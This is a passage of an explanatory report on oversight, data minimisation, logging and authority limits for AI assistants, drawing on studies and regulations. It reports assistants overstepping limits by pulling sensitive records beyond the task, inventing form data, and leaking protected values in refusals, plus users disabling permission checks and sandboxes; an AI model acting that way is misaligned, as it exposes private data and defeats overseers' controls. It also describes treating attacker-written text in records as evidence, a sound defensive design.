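Doctors also worry about malpractice claims. For *It's still 100% on me*, Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 US physicians about an imaginary AI tool that recommends drugs and doses. The physicians talked through a case using a mock-up of the tool's screen.

The physicians expected to remain responsible for the patient whatever the tool recommended, but they didn't know how a court would treat their clicks. Their record systems show safety warnings for some high-risk drugs, and doctors must click to confirm they have reviewed the risks. That click becomes part of the medical record. The physicians wondered whether opening an AI explanation would count in the same way, and whether ticking a box to correct the tool would make them responsible for its errors. One would avoid the tool's feedback feature and email the medical director instead.

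A detailed record can therefore discourage the scrutiny it is meant to document. A hospital could reduce the problem by telling doctors which actions it records, who can see them, and whether feedback becomes part of the patient's record.

Mansi and colleagues identified four kinds of information that the physicians needed:

- professional guidelines and peer-reviewed research to compare with the recommendation
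- the hospital's own guidelines, which may differ for local reasons
- material to help them explain a treatment to the patient
- contact details for specialists, and for staff who can fix the tool

The first two partly match the sources that the FDA guidance asks for. The last is closer to escalation, because doctors can ask a colleague and document the advice. One physician had testified in a malpractice case where a doctor followed a colleague's advice that went against professional guidelines and was liable for the patient's injury. The physician expected the same to apply to advice from an AI tool.

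All but one of the physicians said they would form their own view and check the guidelines before looking at the AI's recommendation. That order should help preserve independent judgment, though it reduces the time the tool might save. The study records what a small group thought about their liability and how they expected to behave, so it doesn't establish what a court would decide.

### Citations and client confidences

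Lawyers had a duty to check their citations long before language models existed. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that the filing's arguments are supported by existing law or by a serious case for changing it.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. The lawyer who did the research had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and ChatGPT said it was. The other lawyer signed the brief without checking the cases. The judge imposed the fine partly because they had stood by the cases after the court questioned them. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool was not inherently improper, but that lawyers remain responsible for the accuracy of their filings.

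A public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 such decisions worldwide by November 2025 and more than 1,000 by spring 2026. Many involve people who represented themselves. The count can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many filings involve AI or how many false citations go unnoticed.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. How much a lawyer checks the output should depend on the tool and the task. A lawyer must get the client's informed consent before entering their confidential information into a tool that learns from its inputs, and a standard clause in the engagement letter isn't enough. The opinion is advisory, and each state sets the binding rules.

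Specialist legal research tools reduce the need for checking but don't remove it. The best independent test of the major products is still *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues), first released in 2024. The researchers asked roughly 200 legal questions and counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated in more than 17% of their answers, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research did so in 33%. The rate for GPT-4 without a legal database was 43%.

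Those products have changed since then. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI published a comparison in which three legal research tools and ChatGPT scored 74–78% overall, while lawyers scored 69%. The test left out Westlaw and Lexis and used a different scoring system, so it can't show how much those two have improved. The results suggest that AI research can compete with a lawyer's first attempt, but the person who signs the filing still has to open the cited cases.

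### Logs and human oversight in the EU

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. An assistant that repairs refund code would not normally count as high-risk.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk AI system to record events automatically. The logs must help to identify risks and let the organisation using the system monitor how it works. Providers and the organisations using their systems must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Except for some biometric systems, the article doesn't list what each entry must contain, so a log could comply without linking every output to its sources.

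Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's purpose, limitations and accuracy, including how the provider measured that accuracy. The accuracy figure describes the system as a whole, so if a system is right 95% of the time, a recruiter still doesn't know whether a particular applicant's score is one of the errors.

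Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start taking effect in August 2026, but amendments adopted this year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by EU safety rules.

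The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and isn't limited to high-risk systems. Article 5 requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. Article 25 requires organisations to build these requirements into their systems and, by default, to process only the data necessary for each purpose.

If the shop's customer lives in France, this duty covers the refund job. The shop would struggle to justify sending the assistant the customer's home address and part of a card number, so masking those fields would be both a sensible precaution and a way to comply with the law.

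### Guidance on agents and a design for security work

Official guidance on AI agents covers more of the four requirements but is mostly voluntary. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit the tools and data an agent can access. It also recommends human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action, and warns about automation bias. In the United States, NIST's planned guide to agent identity would not create a legal duty either.

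Security operations offer a more detailed example of how the requirements could fit together. Analysts search records from computers, accounts and email for signs of an attack. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun, 2026) proposes a broker that stands between the AI and those records.

Suppose an analyst wants to find suspicious scheduled tasks, which attackers can use to run a program automatically. The AI proposes a search based on a template that the security team has approved. The broker checks the analyst's identity, the data source, the period covered, the number of results and the cost. It can approve, change or reject the search, or refer it to a person. Sensitive searches always need human approval.

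The search can only read data. Many developers in the Microsoft survey wanted the same limit for infrastructure work, but De La Cruz and colleagues warn that read-only access doesn't remove all risk. A broad search can still expose private information, cost too much or lead to a misleading conclusion. The records may also contain text written by an attacker, for example in a file name, so the design treats such text as evidence and never as an instruction.

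When the results arrive, the AI has to separate what the records contain from its own interpretation. The system saves the request, the material the AI retrieved, the search, the broker's decision, any approvals, the results and the analyst's conclusion. If something goes wrong, a manager can then tell whether the AI planned badly, the controls failed or the tool didn't suit the work.

The design doesn't cover actions such as disabling an account, which would need separate controls. De La Cruz and colleagues haven't shown that the design works in a live security team. They recommend starting with synthetic data, then piloting the AI with limited read-only access to real records and oversight by analysts, before any wider use.

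### Where the duties stop short

The duties differ most in what they require a human reviewer to see:

| Duty | Applies in December 2026? | What the reviewer must be able to see |
|---|---|---|
| FDA exemption for decision support | Yes, if a developer wants to avoid the device rules | The basis of each recommendation; the guidance adds sources, testing and missing data |
| HIPAA minimum necessary | Yes | Not covered; the rule limits patient data |
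| US lawyers' duty to check filings | Yes | Not specified; lawyers must find and check the authorities themselves |
| AI Act, Articles 12 to 14 | No, from December 2027 at the earliest | Enough to interpret the output, with no detailed list |
| GDPR data minimisation | Yes | Not covered; the rule limits personal data |

A human review requirement is weak if it doesn't specify what the reviewer must see. Under the AI Act, a provider could give a recruiter a score, a general accuracy figure and a button to reject the result. It is debatable whether that would count as effective oversight, but the recruiter would have little basis for disagreeing with a particular score. The FDA guidance is the best model because it calls for showing reviewers the sources and what information is missing about the individual case, and it considers whether they have time to use them.

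None of the duties requires a calibrated confidence estimate for each answer. The FDA guidance comes closest, with its advice on missing and unexpected data. The duties also don't require faithful citations, which name the sources the tool actually used to produce its answer. A lawyer has to confirm that a case exists and supports the argument, but a case the tool found after writing its answer would pass that check.

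The access limits in HIPAA and the GDPR also cover less than least privilege does. Their minimisation rules apply only to personal data, so they would not stop an assistant from deleting a folder of refund code that contains none.

Authority limits have the least support in these rules. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that a person be able to stop a high-risk system, but it doesn't require the system to stop itself when it reaches a decision that someone else should make. The refunds manager would have to notice the voucher question in time.

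## Where the requirements conflict and why people bypass them

When the refund assistant reports that the payment log would show what caused the fault, it reveals that the shop keeps a payment log. This is harmless because everyone who works there knows it. But suppose a support agent asks the assistant why another customer's refund is late, and the reason is a fraud investigation that support staff aren't allowed to know about. The assistant would reveal the investigation by naming the file it couldn't open, but if it leaves the file out, the agent may promise the customer the money by Friday.

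Least privilege and uncertainty signalling are each reasonable here, but the assistant can't fully satisfy both.

### Incomplete answers and hidden records

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that access and privacy controls commonly reduce usefulness, speed or search quality. In tests of *SD-RAG* (2026), a system for selective disclosure, giving the model only summaries of documents improved privacy modestly but caused a comparatively large loss of completeness.

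An assistant can handle the missing part in three ways:

| Approach | What the support agent reads | What it reveals | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent omission | "The refund is in progress." | Nothing | The agent treats the answer as complete |
| General notice | "This answer covers only records you may open." | Nothing, if every answer includes it | The agent can't tell when it matters |
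| Request for access | "A restricted fraud file explains the delay. Ask its owner for access." | The file exists | The customer may hear about the investigation |

GitHub uses silent omission and access requests for different purposes. According to GitHub's *Troubleshooting the REST API*, a program that asks for all of an organisation's repositories receives only those it can access. If it asks for a private repository without proper authentication, GitHub replies "not found" to avoid confirming that the repository exists. In other cases, GitHub returns an error and lists the permissions the program needs. The drawback of the "not found" reply is that a developer with an expired token gets the same message as one who mistyped the name. An assistant that receives it should report "not found or not accessible", never "this repository does not exist".

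In an example from Google Cloud's *Using row-level security with other BigQuery features*, a user who isn't on the access list for a table in Google's BigQuery database gets no rows and a general message that an access policy may have filtered the results. The user learns that the table has a policy, but not whether it hid anything. When even the number of rows is secret, Google Cloud's *Introduction to BigQuery row-level security* recommends separate tables, partly because query time can leak information about hidden rows.

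A reply meant to hide a record's existence has to be identical in every detail to the reply given when no record exists. GitHub once fixed a flaw in which its "not found" page set an extra cookie if a private repository existed. An assistant would make the same mistake if it added its general notice only when the search filter had removed something.

He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, apply this idea to an assistant's statements about its user and its own history. Their design distinguishes internally between a record that doesn't exist, one that is unavailable and one that the user isn't allowed to see. Where the policy requires it, the system gives the user the same non-confirming reply in all three cases and saves the real reason in a protected record for auditors. In 24 hand-written test cases, the software blocked or qualified all 19 unsafe statements and kept all five legitimate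 ones. A simpler rule based on source labels let through 18 of the 19 unsafe statements. The tests didn't involve a language model, so they show only that the software follows its rules.

The right approach depends on whether the record's existence is itself secret. The payment log's existence isn't, so the assistant should name the log and ask for access. To avoid revealing that a fraud file exists, the assistant could give every enquiry about a late refund the same reply: "I can't confirm a date. Please check with the refunds desk before you promise one." The refunds desk may open fraud files, so the support agent has a safe next step and learns nothing about the investigation. The shop must then give up part of its uncertainty reporting. Separating "no matches" from "refused" in the list of sources helps the developer, but here that distinction should appear only in the protected log.

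Careful wording can't reliably protect a record that the model has already read. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) describes 895 adversarial trials in which the model had a protected value in its context. It leaked the value in 52 of them, and 27 of those leaks were refusals that quoted the value. In a case from *PrivacyPeek* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 had to check the status of a clinical trial and also opened a confidential assessment outside its task. Its main answer left out what it had learned, that a participant had wanted to withdraw and was persuaded to stay, but it revealed this when asked a follow-up question.

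The absence of a leak is also poor evidence that a permission works. In *MemArena* (2026), a test of personal memory assistants, 4,202 of 5,475 attempts to obtain protected facts produced no leak, but usually because the assistant had failed to retrieve the fact rather than because it had applied the permission. The same assistant could therefore leak more if its memory improved.

An assistant's questions can also reveal restricted information. *Sensitivity-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Intent Clarification* (2026) considers an assistant that helps citizens narrow their requests for government documents. If it asks "Do you mean the inquiry into the minister or the one into the department?", it confirms that both inquiries exist. Such an assistant should base its questions only on material the requester is allowed to see.

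### Filling the gap from somewhere else

Narrow access can also lead an assistant to look for missing information elsewhere. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested web assistants on job applications, product returns, travel bookings and medical forms. The user supplied a summary that lacked one required detail, but the assistant could also access more sensitive records. Some of the forms also encouraged extra disclosure. Many assistants went to the sensitive records and submitted private information that the task didn't need, including details of family members and travelling companions. On the job application, three models instead made up an email address in every run.

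When the researchers told the assistants to use only approved sources and leave missing fields blank, task success fell to 30%, and 77% of the successful forms still disclosed something unauthorised. Success fell partly because a form with a required field left blank counted as a failure even when the assistant had followed the instructions. Checking each field just before submission worked much better, removing over 96% of the unauthorised disclosures without lowering task success any further.

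That check stops the leak but doesn't supply the missing detail, so the assistant also needs an acceptable way to finish without it, such as returning the form with the note "order number required; not in the material I may use". A company that counts every blank as a failure will push its assistants, and the people who configure them, towards broader access or invented answers. The models in this test date from 2025 and early 2026. Newer ones may be more careful, but the incentive would be the same.

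### Records that copy what they should protect

A complete record of an assistant's work can become the least protected copy of everything the assistant read. If the refund log stores the whole ticket, anyone who reads the log to debug the harness can see the customer's address.

The record can also expose a person. For example, a factory manager might ask an assistant to review safety complaints. The assistant might report that the guard on a machine keeps coming loose and cite the complaint, which names the worker who made it in confidence. The manager needs the citation to check the claim, but it also reveals who complained.

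**Redacted logs** leave out the sensitive parts. For example, Google Cloud's BigQuery audit logs include the name of an access policy but omit its filter and list of users. An investigator can see that somebody created or deleted the policy, but needs another source to find out whom it covered. Redaction takes little effort and works well for fields that nobody will need, but someone has to decide in advance which fields those are.

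**References in place of content** make it easier to restrict or delete the content later. The refund log can contain "ticket 4127: prices, voucher, refund" and a hash of those fields, while the ticket stays in the support system under its own access rules. This also eases the conflict between erasure and tamper-evident logs. Erasing a customer's address from a log entry breaks the hash chain, but if the entry contains only a reference and a hash, the shop can delete the ticket and leave the chain intact.

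But a plain hash doesn't protect short values. Anyone who sees the hash of a card's last four digits can hash all 10,000 possibilities and find the match. The software should add a long random value before hashing, store that value with the ticket, and delete both together. Deleting them prevents anyone from using the hash to confirm a guess, but it also means the log can no longer be used to prove what the ticket contained.

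**Separate access for auditors** is for cases where someone does need the content. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) recommends a different view for each audience, with the same action identifier in every view. A developer needs the detailed sequence of steps, and an auditor needs the permissions and policy versions. An affected customer may need only the action that involved them, the authority claimed for it, the organisation responsible and a way to have it corrected. The factory manager could see "complaint 17, held by the safety office", and the safety office could confirm the claim without naming the worker. In a team of four, though, even the date of a complaint may identify who made it.

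References with separate auditor access seem the best default, with redaction for data that no one should need again. The audit view needs limits too, such as a stated reason for each use and a log of who opened what. Without them, a single account could read everything. Employees may also resist the arrangement. Shi and DiFranzo cite research in which record-keeping for accountability raised fears of surveillance, much like the physicians' worries about recorded clicks.

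### Authority that depends on confidence

People are tempted to let an assistant act alone when it is confident and make it ask only when it isn't, which leaves its confident mistakes unreviewed. The assistant in the earlier example diagnosed 100 faults, 40 of them at a stated confidence of 95%. Suppose the harness applies its patches automatically at that level and sends the other 60 diagnoses to a developer. The developer has a chance to catch 27 wrong diagnoses, but another four go straight into use. If the assistant is more overconfident on a new kind of fault, more errors go into use and the developer has less to review, which can be mistaken for an improvement.

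A system can safely reduce an assistant's authority when its confidence is low, as long as high confidence never raises that authority above the limit a person has set. The assistant may still act on a confident error under this rule, but it can do no more damage than the limit allows.

When an assistant's uncertainty leads the harness to reduce its access, the harness should restrict changes rather than reading. The refund assistant is unsure of the cause because it can't see the payment log. Removing more of its read access would make it less certain, which might lead the harness to cut its access again. It should lose permission to apply its patch but still be able to request the one log entry it needs.

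Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes tying authority to evidence about the system instead of its own confidence. A piece of evidence, such as a test result, counts only if it is still valid and applies to present conditions. With *e* for the evidence, *t* for the time and *X* for the state of the system and its surroundings, the condition is:

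Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, Xₜ)

The evidence that passes supports claims about what the assistant can do safely. A policy turns those claims into permissions, which can never exceed a limit that a person sets.

In Shajari's example, an agent has passed tests for trading in normal markets. A severe disruption then makes those tests inapplicable, although the agent hasn't changed. The system can lower the agent's position limits, require approval for each trade or restrict the agent to recommendations. Every change in authority gets a new version number. If the limits shrink while an order authorised under version 41 is still in a queue, the current version becomes 42, and the software that sends orders to the broker rejects the old authorisation.

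The same idea would help the shop. Suppose its refund tests cover only orders in dollars. When the shop starts selling in euros, those tests will still pass, but they don't justify letting the assistant refund euro orders automatically, however confident it says it is.

Shajari tested the design with scripted scenarios and a simulated broker, and doesn't claim that it prevents harm in general. The design's main weakness is that someone has to record which conditions each test assumed. If nobody recorded that a test covered only dollar orders, the euro orders would change nothing. Still, a colleague can find a forgotten assumption by reading the test, which isn't possible with a confidence figure.

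### One reader for everything

Citations, warnings and access requests all take up the same person's time. Suppose the refunds manager opens a message containing the voucher question, five citations, three warnings about untested currencies and a request to read the payment log. The manager can answer only the voucher question, and each of the other items makes the manager a little more likely to skim.

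Most of the experiments on approval fatigue, hedging and citations tested only one of these, so they can't show how much attention each takes from the others. Choudhuri and colleagues report, though, that the developers at Microsoft wanted predictions of a code change's effects to be specific enough to act on but not so exhaustive that people ignore them. One developer wanted an AI reviewer to state which aspects of a change it had checked and how confidently, so that human reviewers could look at the others. Reviewers would have to read that statement, but the aspects already checked would then need less of their attention.

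The best available remedy is to send each item to the person who can act on it and show only what could change that person's decision. The manager gets the voucher question with its two amounts. The developer gets the diff and the main doubt about the cause. The owner of the payment log gets a request for one entry. The other citations and checks go into the record, where the developer can find them.

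Shi and DiFranzo point out that a confirmation that arrives after the payment records consent too late. They would also reserve some attention for actions that affect people other than the user.

### How people get around the limits

Choudhuri and colleagues warn that developers who face too many constraints will "route around the systems entirely". This is their judgment rather than a finding, but it is plausible. If the approved assistant can't open the ticket, the developer might paste it into a personal chatbot account. The customer's address then leaves the shop, no log records it, and none of the shop's limits apply, so one overly strict rule can defeat all four requirements.

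Unapproved use was common even before most companies had agents. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Almost half of the employees admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy, such as putting company information into public tools. Employees may under-report such use. The survey also can't distinguish those who were avoiding a restrictive tool from those whose employer offered none.

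The evidence on disabled safeguards is stronger because some of it comes from usage data. The Claude Code users who bypassed permission checks and the developers who turned off their sandboxes removed limits from an approved tool. That fits the warning, although some of them may have been working in disposable environments where the checks served little purpose.

Most of the evidence on over-broad access comes from surveys by or for companies with a commercial interest in the subject. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) describes a survey of 202 IT and security leaders for the security company Cequence. Of these, 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% had done the work to ensure it. *Global CISO Insights 2026*, from the identity management company Okta, reports that fewer than half of more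 than 300 security executives could confidently say where their agents were, what those agents could access or what they were authorised to do. It also describes companies that rely on shared credentials with broad permissions.

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), an October report on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, found that 70% of organisations let AI take actions without human sign-off and that 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. The 70% is less alarming than it sounds, because respondents said that AI now made decisions and took actions that would have needed approval a year earlier, which could mean anything from sorting tickets to changing a live database. The more worrying figure is the roughly three in ten who would let an agent change a production environment with nobody checking its work.

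Even combined, the two headline figures don't establish that most organisations have unsupervised agents they can't audit. If everyone answered both questions, the share with both problems could be anywhere from 21% (70 + 51 − 100) to 51%. The answers also depend on the wording. When asked whether they had visibility into how AI systems access data, 84% said yes.

The article's explanation comes from Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security company Illumio. He says that it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and that nobody wants to disrupt the workflow that made it useful. Companies therefore plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, but "that day rarely comes". Illumio has a commercial interest in this argument, though the temptation to keep one broad token is consistent with it.

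Together, these findings are good evidence that people remove limits and grant too much access, but weak evidence of how strict a limit must be before they do. A company can find out by tracking how often its harness refuses legitimate work, how long people wait for access and how often they switch a control off. If the same request keeps coming up and the owner always grants it, the rule is probably wrong. If the rule is right, getting approval has to be quick, so the harness should fill in the request and the owner should answer within the hour.

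### The refund job at two levels of stakes

The refund job touches two systems. The test system holds invented orders, and the developer can rebuild it in minutes. The live payment system sends real money to customers, including several hundred who may have received too little because of the fault.

| Requirement | Test system | Live payment system |
|---|---|---|
| Authority scoping | Edit the refund code and run the tests freely; try out a voucher rule if the code marks it as an assumption | Propose corrections under the manager's confirmed rule; stop at any order the rule doesn't cover |
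| Source tracing | Link the patch to the ticket and the test run | Link each payment to its order, the versions of the rule and code, and the approval; store references instead of customer details |
| Uncertainty signalling | Give the likely cause and one list of untested cases | Send any order with missing evidence to a person; never release a payment because of a confidence figure |
| Least privilege | Write only to the refund code; no live credentials and no outside connections | Read only the prices, voucher, return and refund for affected orders; no power to pay |

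On the test system, the assistant can build both versions of the voucher rule for the manager to compare, and the developer reviews one combined diff at the end. People therefore have little reason to switch the controls off. The missing credentials matter far more than any prompt, because without them a mistaken command can't reach a customer.

The patch goes live only after the developer accepts it and the manager confirms the rule. The assistant then calculates the corrections and passes them to a separate payment program. The manager sees one request, perhaps for 300 customers and $4,200 in total, with the largest amounts and a few ordinary cases to check by hand. Once the manager approves that exact list, the program makes those payments and rejects any others. It also rejects euro orders until somebody has tested them.

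Some of those customers may be under investigation for fraud. The payment program can check this, but the assistant can't. The program returns "needs manual handling" for orders from customers under investigation, the same status it gives for expired cards and closed accounts, and the refunds desk handles them all. This status hides the investigations only while expired cards and closed accounts make up most of the list.

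The shop should rate each system's stakes by the data it holds as well as by what it can do. If a developer copies real orders into the test system to make tests more realistic, nobody can lose money there, but the customers' details need the same protection as on the live system.
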